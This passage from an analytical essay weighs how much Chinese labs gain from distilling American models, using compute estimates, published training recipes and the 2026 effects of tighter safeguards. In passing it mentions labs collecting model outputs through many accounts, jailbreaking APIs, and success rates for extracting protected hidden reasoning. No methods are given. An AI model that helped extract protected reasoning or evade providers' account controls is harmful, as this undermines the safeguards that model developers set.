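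DeepSeek ran into a similar limit with V3.2, a late version of its V3 model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported that the model was comparable to GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks. A version that used more compute performed at gold-medal level in the international mathematics and programming olympiads. But V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models, which the company attributed to "fewer total training FLOPs."

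DeepSeek planned to fix this by scaling up pretraining, even though Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek was collecting Claude's answers around the same time. V4's pretraining took about three times as much compute as V3's. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the larger V4 model had the best general world knowledge of any open model but trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller V4 model had much less world knowledge than the larger one, which DeepSeek had expected because bigger models retain more from pretraining.

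DeepSeek's explanation for V3.2's shortfall in factual knowledge is a judgment, since the company didn't test it by training the model twice with different amounts of compute. It does agree with the 2023 imitation study, which traced factual knowledge mainly to pretraining. The shortfall matters less when a model can search the web.

A teacher can also help with pretraining by cleaning the data. CNAS lists this as one of four methods of distillation, alongside generating data, extracting reasoning and grading. A lab could use the teacher to rate a few million web pages, train a small model on the ratings and filter the rest with that model. This could be valuable, since Patel and Han found that better data did more for pretraining efficiency than better model designs. But American labs can filter their data with their own models, so this filtering may not narrow the gap much.

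### What the student has to learn for itself

Labs mostly use text from a teacher model near the start of post-training, to show the student what good reasoning looks like. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert says these datasets usually contain around a million prompts. Making the student as good as Kimi K3 then takes "a long, strenuous process" of generating and filtering more data and running reinforcement learning.

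The labs' published recipes fit this description. Z.ai fine-tuned GLM-5, then trained it in separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on text, then applied reinforcement learning to text and images together, according to a comparison in Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter.

An API can't supply the reinforcement learning stage. Lambert explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that the student model has to learn from its own attempts, and that generating them accounts for most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

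A teacher can still grade the attempts, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that distillation during reinforcement learning is becoming more important. Lambert disagrees, arguing that grading by a model is messy and that labs can't afford to use the strongest models for it. His cost objection is the weaker one. Sending a teacher the 5.1 million attempts in the earlier example would cost about $400,000 at $10 per million tokens. If each attempt were a 100,000-token agent task, it would cost about $5 million, which a company like Moonshot could probably pay. Unreliable grades are a bigger problem, because they reward the student for wrong answers. It would also be hard to run a live training job through thousands of accounts that the provider keeps closing.

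*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the strongest case that labs could manage without a teacher model. It argues that a teacher's text only gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. A lab without a teacher can have its own model attempt each problem many times and fine-tune it on the successful attempts. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that reinforcement learning could produce a reasoning model directly from a base model, though less efficiently and with odder results.

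How much compute a teacher saves therefore depends on how often the lab's own model succeeds. Take the high end of Lambert's estimate for the campaigns disclosed in February, 400 billion tokens, and suppose the teacher has 200 billion active parameters. Generating the text takes

C = 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^11) = 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

At 10 percent utilization, which is typical for generating text, that would occupy about 50 H100s for a year. MiniMax's R&D budget would have paid for around 7,000. So distillation can't be much of "a shortcut to more compute," as Lambert calls it, if that refers to the chips a large lab borrows.

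If the lab's own model solved only one problem in 50, however, it would need 50 attempts for each usable answer. At the same compute per attempt, that would take about 2,500 H100s for a year. The teacher is valuable mainly because it can solve problems the student rarely solves.

More capable models aren't always better teachers. Lambert reports that text from some teachers unexpectedly makes students worse, and that developers of open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to the strongest models. Often a smaller model is the best teacher. This makes distillation harder to do well, but it also means a lab may lose less than expected when the newest model becomes unavailable.

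American labs combine distillation and pretraining too. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the startup Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently and used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 only to start fine-tuning. Thinking Machines still needed its own base model even though it had legal access to a strong teacher model.

### How much compute distillation saves

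In April 2026 Epoch AI considered three ways a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI doesn't expect smaller labs to invent better methods than the leaders, who have more compute for experiments and pay researchers more.

Copying can work quickly. After DeepMind revealed AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar model, RoseTTAFold, in only seven months. The team knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80 percent on an accuracy measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half as much compute.

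But leading labs also copy, perhaps faster than the labs behind them. Epoch AI reports secondhand that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models within about two weeks of their announcement. And a lab that learns a new method still has to start a training run to use it. If the run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap.

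Training on a stronger model's outputs looks more promising because it helps followers more than leading labs, which have no better public model to learn from. Epoch AI studied the small models that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Qwen and found that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by orders of magnitude on MATH.

The saving looks smaller next to R1 itself. The table gives each student's size and scores as percentages of R1's.

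| Student | Active parameters | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 86 | 97 | 87 | 91 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 38 | 97 | 83 | 87 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 19 | 95 | 69 | 70 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 | 86 | 47 | 36 |

Training the 7-billion-parameter student on as many tokens as R1's base model would take about a fifth of the compute. That student scores nearly as high as R1 on MATH-500 but less than 70 percent as high on GPQA Diamond. Training the student that comes closest to R1 on all three tests would take only 14 percent less compute than the base model.

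Epoch AI also looked for compute savings that hold across many abilities. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of the method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound. The true saving was probably smaller, because the token count leaves out the compute used to produce the teachers' text. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says the synthetic data took millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer, plus cloud credits.

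OpenAI's mini models are Epoch AI's other example. OpenAI distills them from larger models, and their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters. Yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. Voters may not notice missing knowledge, though, and the mini models often do worse on tests of recall. OpenAI can read its own teachers' hidden reasoning and exact probabilities, so a lab with only API access to a teacher should expect a smaller gain from distillation.

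From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher matched the teacher's broad abilities.

Simple arithmetic also suggests why a tenfold saving would be difficult. Let p be the share of a model's training compute that goes to pretraining. If distillation removed the need for all other training but left pretraining unchanged, then

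maximum saving = 1 / p

Reinforcement learning reportedly took about half of Grok 4's compute, which would make p about a half and limit the compute saving to a factor of two. To save more, a lab has to shrink pretraining and hope the teacher's text makes up for a weaker base model. This seems to work better for reasoning than for knowledge, judging by the models distilled from R1 and OpenAI's mini models.

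If "several-fold" means three to five, a lab with 10% of the leader's compute would perform as if it had 30–50%. That is roughly enough to explain a seven-month lag. But if the multiplier stays constant, the remaining disadvantage grows with the compute gap. If OpenAI trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, about 45 times the compute used for Kimi K3, a lab with K3's compute would still effectively have 9 to 15 times less than OpenAI.

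### How much of China's progress it explains

Anthropic says in its February post that Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, so their progress doesn't show that chip controls have failed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that if the United States stopped both distillation and illicit access to chips, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is close to the lag expected from a ten- to twentyfold gap in compute alone. But the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because Chinese labs also lose chips in that scenario.

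Anthropic also argues that labs need a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively. This is true of pretraining the student and of the reinforcement learning that follows, but fine-tuning on the teacher's answers takes very little compute. Tighter chip controls would therefore limit what a lab can build with those answers more than its ability to collect and train on them.

Lambert is more skeptical. In February he wrote that distillation was not a "crucial factor" in Chinese labs' post-training, and that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect, but he thought MiniMax's and Moonshot's much larger collections could meaningfully improve a model. He has since argued that distillation is becoming less important, because reinforcement learning now contributes more of a model's final performance. It remains most useful when a lab enters a new field, such as research-level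 physics, where American models are far ahead.

In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert says it is important to stop Chinese labs from jailbreaking American APIs, though he dislikes the term "distillation attacks." The February article predates most of the evidence on volume. Anthropic has now attributed more than 12 times as many exchanges to Chinese labs as it had then.

Others credit the skill of Chinese engineers. Lambert (2026) reports in *Interconnects* that Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, thinks Moonshot is probably as skilled as the American labs but has much less compute. Patel notes that Google DeepMind, Meta and the makers of Grok have regularly fallen behind the best Chinese labs despite spending more. This is good evidence that compute isn't enough, but it doesn't show how much distillation has helped the Chinese labs.

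Just Security argues instead that China's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone, and cites a senior American official who said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. If so, some of the apparent efficiency is compute that outsiders did not count.

Distillation may help labs more with data than with compute. American labs pay companies such as Surge and Mercor for examples written by experts, and China has no comparable industry. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after visits to most of China's leading labs, argues that independent startups distill to fill this gap, while labs inside large companies can use their parent companies' data. Anthropic later attributed far more exchanges to Alibaba than to any startup, which doesn't fit that distinction well.

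CNAS treats China's lack of a training-data industry as a sign that Chinese labs depend on distillation, while Interconnected describes it as a problem the labs could solve fairly easily. Both could be right, because China has plenty of experts who could write training data, but recruiting them and checking their work would take time and money.

Benchmark scores don't settle whether distillation can replace frontier pretraining. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and are further behind on abstract puzzles. CNAS points out that this would happen if science and programming are easier to distill, but also if Chinese labs concentrate on commercially useful skills. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models.

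### What happened when access became harder

American labs made their models harder to distill in the second half of 2026. Besides the reductions Anthropic reported in October, OpenAI saw a drop in its internal tests. O'Shei reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Lambert wrote in February that fully restricting distillation seemed almost impossible. That now looks too pessimistic for hidden reasoning, although customers can still collect final answers.

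The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is the closest thing to a natural experiment. A person familiar with the matter blamed it partly on such safeguards. Z.ai still hoped to release the roughly 3-trillion-parameter model by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. The new limits on renting American chips abroad could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

If that person is right, distillation was useful enough that losing some of it affected the schedule. But a delay from November to the end of the year is only a month or two. A lab that relied on distillation instead of pretraining would probably have had much more trouble.

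The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one anonymous source and there are other plausible causes. GLM-5.5 is four times the size of the 750-billion-parameter model behind GLM-5.4, and larger training runs can bring new technical problems. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Z.ai has also begun using a new data center with Chinese chips. The data center may have needed time to work reliably.

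The chip rule came too late to explain much of the delay so far, unless data centers had started turning Chinese customers away in advance. But if GLM-5.5 comes out in March 2027, outsiders will have no good way to tell how much of the delay came from missing chips and how much from missing training data.

The release date could also understate the effect, because a lab can stay on schedule by accepting a weaker model. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on November 23 and says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Independent tests could show whether better engineering has made up for some of what Z.ai lost.

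The safeguards also did not cut Chinese labs off from all teacher models. Constantin reports that Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. An analysis of word choice suggested that DeepSeek had earlier switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, though Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give that analysis. Labs can also use one another's open models. We can therefore learn something from the delay about the effect of losing the reasoning of two companies' models, but not about losing distillation altogether.

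Moonshot seems to depend more on chips than on any particular teacher model. A person familiar with the company said the safeguards had slowed its work, but Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses all its overseas compute. This comparison is rough, because the source described the slowdown only vaguely and the doubling is a worst-case forecast. Moonshot is already trying to rent more chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

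### Models that outsiders can't query

A more complete defense is to keep the strongest models private. While Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, Chinese labs could not have reached it through fake accounts and would have had to get into a partner's systems.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out. Lambert therefore thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher, but the American security agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Five weeks is too short to have changed K3's pretraining but long enough for fine-tuning, since 2,000 H100s could train K3 on 100 billion tokens in about a day. Moonshot would also have had to collect Fable 5's answers and repeat much of the reinforcement learning that comes after fine-tuning, so a large contribution is hard to fit into the schedule, though a small one is plausible.

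A lab can't distill a competitor's model until it is released, so any ability the lab gets only through distillation will lag by at least the time the model was withheld. Suppose an American lab uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese lab then needs three months to collect the model's answers and train on them. Even if the distillation works perfectly, the Chinese model will come out at least seven months after the American lab began using the original.

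A lab that never releases its strongest model can still use it to generate training data for its public models, and Lambert says frontier labs already do this. Outsiders can then distill some of the private model's abilities from the weaker public models. Interconnected predicts that restricted releases will be only "a temporary setback" for Chinese labs, because the labs can eventually find other sources of data. This prediction is more plausible for skills that Chinese experts can demonstrate than for abilities that exist only in a private model.

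A Chinese lab could also develop abilities that no available teacher has. A student model can become more capable than its teacher, although Interconnected argues that this is impossible. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to Anthropic distilling Sonnet well from versions of Opus. Reinforcement learning can also take a student past its teacher on tasks whose answers a program can check. At that point, though, the lab is doing its own frontier research, and has to pay for the experiments and failed runs that distillation had let it avoid.

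American labs can use their private models to speed up their research. Epoch AI thinks the speedup is modest so far but expects it to grow within a few years. If it does, the gap in ability between American and Chinese models could widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.
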